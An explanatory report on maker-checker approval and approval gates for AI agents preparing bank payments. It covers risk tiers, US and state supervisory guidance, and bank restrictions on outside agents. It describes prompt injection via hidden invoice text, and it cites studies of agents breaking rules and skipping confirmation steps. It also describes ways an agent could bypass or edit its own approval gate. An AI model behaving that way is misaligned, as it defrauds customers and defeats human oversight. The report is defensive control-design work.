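# Maker-checker and dual-control approval for actions initiated by AI agents in banks

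## How two-person approval works in banks, and what an AI agent changes

Maker-checker is an internal control in which one person, the maker, prepares a sensitive action and a different person, the checker, approves or rejects it before it can take effect. Banks use it for payments, changes to customer records, new user accounts and most other actions where a mistake would be expensive. They designed the control around two employees. Some banks, and the finance departments of some of their corporate clients, now give the maker's work to an AI agent, meaning software built on a language model that plans steps and acts in other systems through tools. Such an agent can read an invoice, look up the supplier and fill in the payment, and it is technically able to approve the payment too.

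### One supplier payment

If a bank owes a cleaning contractor $18,400 for a month's work, a clerk in accounts payable (the maker) selects the contractor from the supplier list, enters the amount, invoice number and payment date, attaches the invoice and submits the payment. Before any money moves, the system holds the payment at a point called the approval gate. It marks the payment as pending, locks its fields and queues it for the people who hold approval rights for payments of that type and size. The clerk cannot approve it, even with approval rights over other payments, because the system compares the maker's and approver's user IDs and rejects the approval if they match.

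The checker logs in under a separate ID, opens the invoice and compares it with the entry. The checker confirms that the account number, amount and currency are right, that someone ordered the work, and that the bank hasn't already paid for it. If anything is wrong, the checker rejects the payment with a reason and it goes back to the clerk. Any correction has to be approved again, since otherwise a maker could get a correct payment approved and change the account number afterwards. If everything matches, the checker approves the payment. The system records who approved what and when, and only then sends the instruction to the payment network.

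Bankers have several overlapping names for two-person approval. The four-eyes principle is the rule that no sensitive action takes effect until a second party has approved it. Maker-checker is the form the rule usually takes in banking software. Dual control is broader and covers any arrangement in which two parties must both act before something happens, even if neither reviews the other's work. An example is a vault that opens only with two employees' keys.

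Segregation of duties divides a whole process, rather than a single action, so that no one person controls all of it. For example, one employee adds the contractor to the supplier list, another enters the payment, a third approves it, and a fourth compares the ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month. A bank can apply maker-checker correctly to every payment and still lack segregation of duties. If the clerk who enters payments can also add suppliers, the clerk can invent a contractor, and the checker will find that the invoice and the account number agree because the clerk supplied both.

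### What the second person is for

The checker does two jobs, which are easy to run together. One is catching honest mistakes. Suppose the clerk gets 1 payment in 100 wrong and the checker misses 1 wrong payment in 10. Then 1 payment in 1,000 goes out wrong:

P(wrong payment goes out) = P(maker errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the maker erred)

The result depends almost entirely on the last term, which stays near one in ten only while the checker works from the invoice. A checker who works from the clerk's typed entry, or who trusts the clerk and skims, will miss most of what the clerk missed. Mistakes that maker and checker tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and as they become more common, the last term rises towards 1. At 1, the checker catches none of the clerk's errors, so the bank makes 1 wrong payment in 100, as it did without a checker, while paying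 an extra salary.

Two-person approval is also meant to make theft require collusion. A clerk who wants to steal $18,400 by sending it to a cousin needs a checker who either cooperates or doesn't look closely. Even a mediocre checker deters some fraud, because a clerk who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported, and one who acts alone usually can't tell which payments the checker will read closely.

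Both jobs depend on four conditions that two human employees mostly meet by default: the checker judges independently of the maker, neither can use the other's credentials, the checker has time to review the action, and the checker can lose a bonus or a job over a bad approval given in their name. These conditions also fail among humans, as when colleagues share passwords or clear forty approvals in the last half hour of a Friday, but an AI agent makes all four harder to meet.

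### Where an agent strains the control

The first problem an AI agent can create is that checkers have less time for each payment. A clerk might enter 60 payments in a day, which one checker can review in three hours at three minutes each. If an agent prepares 2,000 a day, reviewing them at the same pace takes 100 hours, or more than twelve checkers working eight-hour days. A single checker would have about 14 seconds for each payment. These figures are only illustrative, but a larger computing budget increases the agent's output without making people read faster. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can shorten reviews further.

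Clerks make scattered mistakes, but an AI agent that misunderstands something can repeat the same mistake every time. Suppose an agent treats 400 credit notes, which record money that a supplier owes back, as invoices to pay. If clerks had made 400 unrelated mistakes, a checker who misses one in ten would let about 40 through and almost never all 400. When the mistakes are all the same, the extreme case is that the checker either recognizes the pattern and stops them all or finds it plausible and approves them all. The average loss is still 40 payments, but there is now a one-in-ten chance of losing all 400. Repetition can also help because a checker whose attention varies through the day gets many chances to spot the mistake, and spotting it once can expose the rest, provided the checker is still opening invoices.

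It also helps only if the invoices and records are independent of the agent. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion column on US guidance, says that when several agents work in one process, the output of one becomes the input of the next and flawed decisions spread. If one agent logs the contractor's work as complete and another prepares the payment from that log, a checker who compares the two is not checking the payment against an independent record.

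An AI agent also weakens the collusion requirement, though less obviously. It has no personal motive to steal, but language models do not reliably separate text they should act on from text they should only read. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, a technique called prompt injection. For example, the attacker could use white text on a white background in a PDF invoice to tell the agent that the contractor's account number has changed, and a clerk looking at the page would not see it. Outsiders have long fooled human clerks with forged invoices, but planted text lets them steer the maker directly and repeatedly, without bribing or even speaking to anyone inside the bank. The human checker is then the only person who can stop the payment.

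AI agents also make separate credentials harder to interpret. The system in the contractor's case enforces the four-eyes principle by comparing user IDs. If an agent works through an employee's login, the record doesn't show which of them acted, and the agent gains any rights the employee has to approve other people's payments. Giving the agent its own ID fixes that problem, but a clerk could still write the agent's instructions, have it prepare a payment under its own ID, and then approve the payment. The system would let the payment through because the two IDs differ. This may be an adequate check on honest error, since a person has reviewed a machine's work, but it is almost useless against fraud because the clerk controls both the preparation and the approval. Segregation of duties would require that nobody who can change the agent's instructions, or the records it relies on, can approve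 its payments.

Finally, an agent bears no consequences for its mistakes. This matters only somewhat when the agent is the maker, because the checker is still a named person. Still, a human maker's accountability keeps some errors from reaching the checker. A clerk who is unsure of an account number phones the supplier, partly because the mistake would be the clerk's own. If an agent approves too, nobody bears the consequences unless the bank has decided in advance who will. The American Banker column proposes testing whether a bank could tell its regulator, "without making a phone call first", which individual, rather than which committee, answers for each agent in its critical processes.

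Maker-checker also inspects only one action at a time, a limit that agents make more serious. An agent might update the contractor's account number in the morning and prepare the payment in the afternoon. Each step could pass its own review, even though the two together send money to a thief. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, said in an interview for *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that auditors are used to testing individual steps, such as a transaction approval. He argued that with agents they must also test the whole sequence, including the agent's authority and the paths nobody expected it to take.

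### The US supervisory position

The main US guidance on how banks should manage their models excludes AI agents. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it on April 17, 2026, as Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces SR 11-7, from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

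The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, where the agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for whatever the document does not cover. Their definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Suppose an agent prepares a payment, a conventional statistical model scores it for fraud, and a fixed rule holds any payment above $10,000 for a checker. The guidance covers the fraud score but not the agent or the approval rule.

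Some of the excluded ideas would have applied well here. The agencies want "effective challenge" of models from people with the expertise to criticize, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to force a change. Those qualities also fairly describe a good checker. The agencies also warn that models relying on common data or assumptions can fail together, which is the correlated-error problem.

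The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models the guidance covers. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC bulletin also announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

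How much freedom this leaves a bank is debatable. The American Banker column accepts that the 2011 guidance fitted language models badly and that the agencies were right to stop applying it to them, but it criticizes them for putting nothing in its place. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its agents. That prediction has held up. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions, which creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank whose agent prepares payments should therefore expect questions about its approval controls, but the model-risk guidance does not specify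 what answer would be sufficient.

### Agents that customers send in

A bank that runs its own agent chooses the software, issues the agent's ID, sets its limits and decides who checks its payments. A company whose finance department runs an agent inside its own payment software has the same control. But when a customer's personal AI assistant logs in to the bank's website, the bank sees a valid username and password. Daly reports that banks have trouble telling whether the customer authorized the activity that follows or a rogue agent is responsible. An agent with the login can usually both enter and confirm a payment, because ordinary consumer payments don't have a separate checker.

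In a single week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all responded by saying that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Daly reports that Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have also restricted or blocked such agents. Meta had launched an assistant called Muse in September, and Schwab was blocking it dozens of times a week.

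The banks' restrictions differ. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was stopping outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). Citi bars agents from logging in and transacting but still lets customers grant some data-sharing providers read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America told CNBC that a human should approve money leaving an account, in effect a checker on the customer's side. It is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI system authorizes. It has also emailed customers asking them not to give their passwords to AI assistants. Customers who do so may be responsible for what the agent does, subject to consumer protections (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their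 passwords*).

These bans are weaker evidence that agents are dangerous than they first appear, because the banks would have a financial reason to keep outside agents away even if the agents were perfectly safe. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle cash into higher-yielding products. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings. The security worry is probably real too. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference months earlier, in June, said banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

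The line is less clear for corporate clients. The October announcements mostly concern consumer accounts, though Daly writes that reports of rogue agents have raised questions about corporate payments too. An agent can prepare a batch of payments in the company's own software, for a treasurer to release, without having to pose as a person to the bank. If it instead uses the bank's web portal through the treasurer's login, it does pose as a person, and the bank may find it hard to tell apart from Muse.

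## Sorting an agent's actions by value, reversibility and customer impact

Nobody can carefully review all 2,000 actions that an agent might prepare in a day, so a bank has to decide which ones to hold for approval and which to let run. The practical way is to decide in advance for each type of action, such as "refund a late fee of up to $25" or "release a wire above $50,000". Staff list everything the agent's tools allow it to do, estimate how much harm each type of action could cause if it were wrong, and assign each type to an approval tier, a group of actions with the same approval requirement.

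The examples here use four tiers, though a bank could use more or fewer. In tier 0, the action runs and the system logs it. In tier 1, the action also runs, but an employee later reviews a sample of these actions. A tier 2 action waits for approval from one human checker, and a tier 3 action waits for approval from two. The line between tiers 1 and 2 matters most because nobody reviews a tier 0 or tier 1 action before it takes effect.

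This sorting depends little on how capable the agent is. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that capability is only part of the decision, and that banks also need to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes, but a $250,000 wire to the wrong account costs the same whichever agent prepared it.

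### The three axes

Value at risk is the largest loss that one wrong action of a given type could cause, before any money is recovered. For a payment, that is the largest single amount the agent can send, which may be far more than it usually sends. A record change has no amount attached, so the bank has to estimate the value from what the record controls. If the bank pays its cleaning contractor $18,400 a month, and the contractor would take two months to complain about missing money, a wrong account number in the contractor's record puts about $36,800 at risk.

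Reversibility is the time and cost of undoing an action. It also depends on whether the bank notices a mistake while it can still be undone. If staff can cancel a payment for four hours but only reconcile the ledger overnight, the payment is irreversible in practice. Some payments reach finality within seconds, after which the sender can no longer revoke them. Correcting a record also may not repair the harm. An employee can correct a customer's address in a minute, but can't retrieve a bank card that was already sent to the wrong address.

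Customer impact covers harm that may never appear as a loss in the bank's accounts. A customer may lose access to their money, be unable to get or keep credit, lose a legal right (for example, by missing the deadline to dispute a charge), or have their data seen by somebody else. These effects have no common unit, so the bank has to rank them on a rough scale, and reasonable people will often rank them differently.

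The scale below puts the axes side by side. The cut-offs are illustrative, and a small bank would probably want lower dollar figures.

| Score | Value at risk | Undoing the action | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Minutes, by the bank alone | None |
| 1 | Up to $1,000 | Same day, by the bank alone | Confusion, or a delay of hours |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | Days, or needs outside help | A delay of days in reaching money or credit, or disclosure of limited data |
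| 3 | Above $50,000 | No reliable way | Loss of access to money or credit, loss of a legal right, or disclosure of sensitive data |

### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an examiner framework published on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, comes closest to an official list of factors. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI in general. Morrison Foerster lists the factors, which include how much a decision matters, whether the bank can reverse it, how it affects customers and finances, and how sensitive the data is. They also include the agent's autonomy and explainability, where it came from, what it has permission to do, and how it and other systems depend on each other. A bank may assess each use case against these factors before deployment and again after a material change.

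Value, reversibility and customer impact cover the factors that describe what an action does. Autonomy, explainability, provenance and permission scope mostly describe the agent and its setup. These four seem to be better reasons to move an action up a tier than down one. For example, a wire deserves more checking if the agent can't explain why it chose the account number, but it is just as hard to recall when the agent explains the choice fluently.

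The framework's main principle is that controls could be stronger where an agent's failure or misuse would have more serious potential consequences. The OCC adds that classification may depend on those consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision to act the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

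That example is a useful corrective because technology reviewers naturally tend to spend the most time on the newest and least familiar model. They may look only briefly at a twenty-line script with access to the wire system because everybody understands it. Even if they understand it correctly, they may still have given it the power to send $250,000.

If human oversight counts toward the classification, though, a bank could rate a use case as low-risk because a person approves every action, and then drop the approval because the use case is low-risk. The bank can avoid this by scoring each action as if nobody were going to review it, choosing the approval requirement from that score, and only then estimating how much risk remains. Risk managers call the risk before review inherent risk and the risk that remains residual risk.

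The OCC also classifies use cases, which are broader than actions. An accounts payable agent is one use case, but it both drafts emails and prepares payments. If the bank assigned a single tier to everything the agent does, a tier strict enough for wires would hold up draft emails, and a tier suited to typical actions would let wires go out unchecked. A bank can reasonably classify the use case to decide who owns the agent and how often to test it, but the approval gate needs a tier for each type of action.

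*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which sets no enforceable standard. An older OCC rule on supervisory guidance bars examiners from criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and bars the agency from bringing an enforcement action on that basis. It also treats numerical thresholds in guidance as examples only. But the same rule lets examiners cite guidance, in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such documents even though they lack the force of a rule. A bank that ignored reversibility when it set its tiers would break no OCC requirement, but it should expect examiners to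 question the omission.

The framework also includes an illustrative tiering method. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### The state supervisors' material

Seven weeks earlier, on September 16, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group for state regulators, released its own resource for examiners. It contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but the OCC supervises most of the very largest, which hold national charters. The resource also applies to state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to the CSBS news release carried by Targeted News Service.

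PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the state material covers generative AI, which the federal model-risk guidance leaves out. By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described AI oversight as part of routine state supervision, with more concrete expectations for how institutions document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. A sensible response for a state-chartered bank is to keep a written list of action types, their scores and the reasons for each score, which it needs anyway to program the approval gate.

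### Eight actions, scored two ways

A bank still has to turn three scores into one tier. One method is a weighted sum. Suppose a bank already sets its payment limits in dollars and therefore gives value the most weight:

score = 0.6 × value + 0.2 × difficulty of undoing + 0.2 × customer impact

It then rounds the score to the nearest whole number to get the tier. The worst-axis method instead ignores the weights and uses the highest of the three scores. The table applies both methods to eight actions.

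| Action | Value | Undoing | Customer | Weighted sum | Tier by sum | Tier by worst axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for an employee to send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund a $12 late fee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a customer's mailing address | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay an $18,400 supplier invoice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Release a $250,000 customer wire | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
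| Freeze an account | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Close an account | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Email a year of statements to an outside address | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |

The letter gets zeros only because an employee sends it. If the agent sent it, that would be a different type of action. Freezing an account scores 0 on value because no money leaves. Lifting the freeze takes minutes, but if the customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime, repairing the damage needs the landlord's help and perhaps another bank's. Closing an account similarly stops incoming wages and outgoing bill payments.

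The methods agree on the first five actions and disagree on the last three. The most serious disagreement concerns the emailed statements. Suppose a customer asks the bank to send them to a mortgage broker and the agent picks the wrong broker. The email costs almost nothing to send, but the bank cannot undo the disclosure. The weighted sum is 1.2, which puts the action in tier 1. The statements therefore go out immediately, and an employee may or may not find the mistake in next week's sample.

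The bank could change the weights, but no set of weights handles every case well. Equal weights would give the email a score of 2.0, enough to require one checker. To put the email in tier 3, the bank would have to cut the weight on value to one-sixth or less. To also put a $250,000 wire of the bank's own money in tier 3, though it harms no customer, the bank would have to cut the weight on customer impact to one-sixth or less. At least two-thirds of the weight would then fall on difficulty of undoing, so permanently deleting a worthless duplicate draft would score at least 2, and the agent would have to wait for a human checker.

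The worst-axis method stops a zero on one axis from cancelling a three on another, but it can be too cautious. Deleting the duplicate draft scores 3 for difficulty of undoing and 0 for everything else, so it would go to two checkers, which is absurd because irreversibility only matters if there is some harm to reverse. A better rule might take the higher of value and customer impact, then subtract one tier if the bank alone can undo the action within minutes and would notice the mistake in time. All eight actions keep their worst-axis tiers under that rule. The deleted draft falls to tier 0, and a $5 million transfer between two of the bank's own accounts, which staff can reverse at once, falls from tier 3 to tier 2.

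Either version takes more staff time than the weighted sum. If 120 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions were freezes, closures or disclosures, and two checkers each spent three minutes on every one, the checks would take 12 staff hours a day. Under the weighted sum, none of those actions would need approval. A bank that can't spare the 12 hours could reasonably withdraw some of those actions from the agent, but lowering their scores to fit the staffing would defeat the purpose of scoring.

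None of the axes measures the harm done by waiting, which matters when freezing an account. If a thief is emptying the account, the customer loses money every minute the freeze spends in a queue. The bank can split the action by letting the agent place a two-hour hold that lapses unless people confirm it, with only the longer freeze in tier 3. In most cases the hold scores no more than 1 on any axis, so the agent can place it immediately. The bank needs staff on duty at all hours to confirm these holds.

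### Where tiers go wrong

An action involving little money can still have a large effect on a customer. The freeze scored 3 because the scale includes access to money, but a bank with approval limits only in dollars would never hold it for approval. Even with a customer axis, an action gets the same score for every customer. A week without access to a $600 balance might barely affect someone with savings elsewhere, but might lead another customer to lose their home. Scoring for the average customer understates the harm to the people most exposed. It is safer to score for a plausible bad case, or to raise the tier automatically for accounts that receive wages or benefits.

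Broad categories create a similar problem. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, uses credit ratings before the financial crisis as an example of under-classification. For a time, markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low-risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a complicated pool built from other mortgage securities. A bank could make the same mistake with an action type such as "update contact details", which might cover both correcting the spelling of a street name and changing a phone number that may receive one-time login codes. These should be separate types with separate tiers. Splitting can go too far, since every extra type needs its own scores and someone to maintain them, but it makes sense wherever two actions under one label have very different worst cases.

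Scoring actions separately also misses harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file, which is tier 0, and saves a summary to a shared folder, also tier 0. If an outside vendor can open that folder, the agent has disclosed personal data, a tier 3 harm, without taking any action above tier 0. The American Banker column contrasts the old model-risk guidance, which governed individual models, with agents that operate as networks, but the contrast also applies to a single agent taking several actions. An agent could also split a large payment into smaller ones that each stay under a threshold, so banks need cumulative limits.

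The OCC includes permission scope and interdependencies among its factors, which suggests scoring combinations of permissions as well as single actions. Access-control teams already list permissions that no single employee should hold together, such as adding suppliers and paying them. They could put reading customer files and writing to externally shared folders on an equivalent list for agents. One action could also raise the tier of a later one. For example, a request for a replacement card could move up a tier for 30 days after a change of address. Neither method catches a combination that nobody thought of, and agents with many tools allow a great many combinations.

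Banks may let the agent choose the tier because language models are good at reading and labelling messy requests. This is the weakness most specific to agents, because an agent that misunderstands a request will probably mislabel it too. If it mistakes a stranger's email address for the customer's own, it will describe the action as sending customers their own statements, which sounds routine. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can also tell the agent to call a change of account number a formatting correction.

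Errors in preparing an action and errors in sorting it can again be correlated. If 1 action in 100 is wrong and the agent puts 1 in 50 in too low a tier, independent errors would coincide in only 1 action in 5,000. A shared misunderstanding could raise that to 1 in 100, so that every wrong action is also in too low a tier. The approval gate might then hold many actions without catching any of the wrong ones.

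Software outside the agent should therefore set the tier, using facts it can look up itself, such as which tool the agent called, how much money the call would move and whether the destination matches an address already on file. The software shouldn't rely on the agent's description of its action. The agent may ask for a higher tier but never a lower one. Any action the software doesn't recognize should go to the top tier by default. This will annoy people whenever the bank adds a new tool, but it forces them to score the tool before the agent can use it freely.

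Scores also go out of date. If a bank moves supplier payments to an instant payment network, a payment that staff could once cancel until the evening becomes irreversible, even though the agent and the invoice have not changed. This is a good reason to follow the OCC's suggestion to reassess after material changes, and to count changes in the surrounding systems as well as changes to the agent. Moving an action to a lower tier because the agent has performed well is a separate decision that needs evidence about the agent's record.

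### When the law asks for a person

Data-protection law can require human review of a decision whatever tier the bank has chosen. In the UK, people generally have a right to know that a firm is making automated decisions and to request human review of them, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). The law firm applies this to payment systems where no person meaningfully reviews transactions as they happen, and concludes that firms must build in a way for people to challenge an agent's decisions. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or consent is the basis for allowing such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention.

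Whether these rules apply depends much more on an action's customer impact than on its value. Paying a corporate supplier, whether $18,400 or far more, isn't usually a decision about an individual, but closing someone's account or refusing them credit is. A bank could therefore ask its lawyers whether these rights apply whenever an action scores 3 for customer impact.

Adding a human checker may not settle the matter, because the review has to be meaningful. If a customer complained that a machine had closed their account, the bank would have a weak answer if its checker had 14 seconds for each closure, saw only the agent's summary and almost never disagreed. Its answer would be better if the checker had read the underlying record and had the authority to overrule the agent.

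A right to request review takes effect after the decision, so it protects people best when the bank can still reverse what it did. If the agent froze an account by mistake, the customer can ask for a person to review the decision and may regain access to the money that afternoon. If the agent emailed the customer's statements to a stranger, the reviewer can confirm the mistake and apologize but can't undo the disclosure.

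## Building an approval step that the agent cannot skip

A tier protects the bank only if the agent cannot act without the required approval. Writing the approval step into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task, does not guarantee this. It is the quickest way to add the step, and the agent will usually follow an instruction such as "Never send a payment above $1,000 until a checker has approved it." But a prompt injection in an invoice or email can override the instruction, and if the agent fails to follow it for any reason, nothing else stops the payment.

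*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with separate control software in simulated price negotiations. A language model sold goods to 50 simulated buyers, who invented family crises, tried to get the seller's bank details or typed fake system commands. The seller broke a rule in 47 of the 50 negotiations with no controls, and in 49 with the rules added to its prompt. When separate software checked each action before it took effect, no violations got through. The software enforced largely the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The prompt result is more informative, though a bank's agent would probably do better because it mostly reads ordinary invoices.

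Models follow instructions much more reliably when nobody is trying to trick them, but some still skip required steps. In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) ran 18 models through simulated card payments, with 90,000 runs in all, including 1,250 checkouts per model. The agent was supposed to get the user's confirmation before paying. Ten models sometimes skipped that step, typically when the user typed a direct request such as "Process my payment". GPT-4.1 completed every checkout correctly, so it scored 100% on an ordinary success measure, but its score for following the steps implies it skipped the confirmation four or five times.

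Eight models, including GPT-5.2, never skipped the confirmation step. Several of the others are small or old, so their failures are weak evidence about the agents that banks would use now. But zero skips in 1,250 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 400. At that rate, an agent that prepares 2,000 payments a day would skip the step for five of them. The test also involved a consumer's own confirmation at a checkout, not a second employee's approval in a bank.

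### Who holds the credential

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who approved a code change previously held the login needed to carry it out, so the same person approved and acted. With an agent, these roles can be separate, because the agent's process may hold the payment system's credential while a person reviews the payment on another screen. If the agent then calls the payment system directly, the money moves whether or not anybody has approved it.

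One solution is to give the credential to a small separate program and keep it from the agent. The agent can only submit a request. The program checks for a valid approval record and does not act without one. In a bank, that program would be the last part of the approval gate.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar change at Microsoft, which moved control of an agent out of the model and into the software around it. Microsoft's engineers assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, whether because of planted text or its own error. They also distrust any control that the agent can inspect or influence. They still favor human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but not for every meaningful action, since a person would then be operating the system one click at a time.

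A bank therefore has to find every way the agent could move money, including unintended ones. An agent whose payment tool sits behind a gate may also have a browser in which the treasurer is logged in to the bank's portal, or write access to the database that feeds the payment file. If the gate emails approval links and the agent can read the checker's mailbox, the agent can approve its own payment. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the gate's rules, limits or list of approvers. These controls are difficult to get right, and *Guarded Commits* assumes they work rather than testing them.

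### One payment through the gate

Suppose an agent prepares the $18,400 payment to the cleaning contractor. A gate built along these lines would handle it as follows.

1. The agent declares the action in a fixed format: payer account, supplier, supplier's account number, amount, currency, invoice number and payment date. It attaches the invoice.
2. The gate identifies the agent from the credential that the bank issued to it, ignoring any name in the request. It also looks up who configured the agent and who started the job, so that it can bar those people from acting as checker.
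3. It compares the request with the agent's mandate, the bank's record of what the agent may do. This one may pay suppliers already on the list, from one account, up to $50,000 a payment. The gate denies anything outside the mandate without troubling a checker, and then applies any limits on running totals.
4. It looks up the tier, which for this payment requires one checker. It locks the request and puts it in the queue.
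5. The checker approves or rejects it. The gate records the decision, the person, the time and the version of the approval rules in force.
6. Just before sending, the gate repeats every check whose answer could have changed. It then sends the payment once and marks the approval as used.

Developers can easily leave out the repeated checks in step 6, because the payment has already passed them. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without them, using simulated banking tasks on Agno, a framework for building agents. In one set of runs, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another authorized payment settled first. The transfer would now break the condition, yet it went out in all four runs for each of three models. In another set, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved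 a different one. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message, again in four runs for each model.

The researchers built these situations to expose faults, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. They show that storing an approval correctly isn't enough if the software never checks whether the approval is still valid. For the contractor's payment, the gate should confirm at 6 p.m. that the supplier is still active, that the account can cover the payment and that the checker hasn't withdrawn the 2 p.m. approval.

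### Tying the approval to one payment

After a checker approves a payment, it could still change before it goes out if the agent resubmits it, another program reformats it, or a clerk edits it. The simplest protection is for the gate to keep its own locked copy and send that copy, so that nothing the agent does after submission can change what is sent.

If the payment has to pass through other systems on its way out, the gate can also store a cryptographic digest, a short string computed from the payment's contents:

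digest = SHA-256(payer account, payee name, payee account, amount, currency, invoice number, payment date)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 64 characters, called a digest. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second payment with the same one. The gate computes the digest when the checker approves the payment, and again from the payment about to be sent. If the two differ, it blocks the payment.

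The bank has to choose carefully which payment details the digest covers. If it covers "supplier 417" but not the account number, somebody can change the account in supplier 417's record after the approval, and the digests will still match. In a batch of 300 payments, the digest has to cover every line, because swapping two account numbers leaves the total unchanged. The gate also has to standardize the format before computing the digest, since "18,400" and "18400.00" produce different digests. Inconsistent formatting causes false alarms, which are irritating but don't let altered payments through.

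A digest doesn't prove who created it. Anyone who can rewrite both the payment and the stored digest can make them match, so the bank should keep approvals where neither the agent nor the payments staff can alter them. A matching digest also doesn't mean the payment is correct. If the checker approved a forged invoice, the gate will still release the payment to the forger.

*Guarded Commits* puts the digest in a record that also fixes the evidence shown to the reviewer and the version of the approval policy. The program that holds the credential confirms that the workflow passed through the required type of approval. If the reviewer edits the item, the record stores digests of the original, the edit and the result. Only the result can go out, and any later change invalidates the approval.

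That treatment of edits is too loose for payments, though it suits a translator correcting a draft. A checker who changes the account number and approves the result has prepared and approved the new payment alone. The edited payment should go to a different checker. The same problem arises if the gate makes the edit. Shi and colleagues' software could replace a forbidden price with the nearest allowed one, which raised the share of negotiations that ended in a valid deal from 60% to 94%. In a bank, a gate that cut a $60,000 payment to $50,000 to fit the agent's limit would be acting as a maker and might underpay the supplier. The gate should return the payment with a reason instead.

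Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on recorded and synthetic data. Their validator correctly classified all 999 artificial workflow plans, accepting the sound ones and rejecting those with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. They also rebuilt records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions, and every digest they could recompute matched. This is good evidence that the record-keeping works. But none of the data came from banks, and nobody attacked the system. The design also leaves out actions that need more than one approver, so it does not yet cover a $250,000 wire in tier 3.

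They also measured how many reviews the system could avoid by reusing earlier approvals or applying fixed rules. For code, it avoided 8.5% of reviews, and its decision differed from the human's in about 1% of those cases. For translations, it avoided 25%, but its decision differed in about 42% of them. Reusing approvals could save reviews when a contractor sends an identical invoice every month, but it could also let through a duplicate payment, which looks the same. To tell them apart, the system would have to compare at least the invoice number and the month of service, and few approvals would then be reusable.

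### Rejections, timeouts and retries

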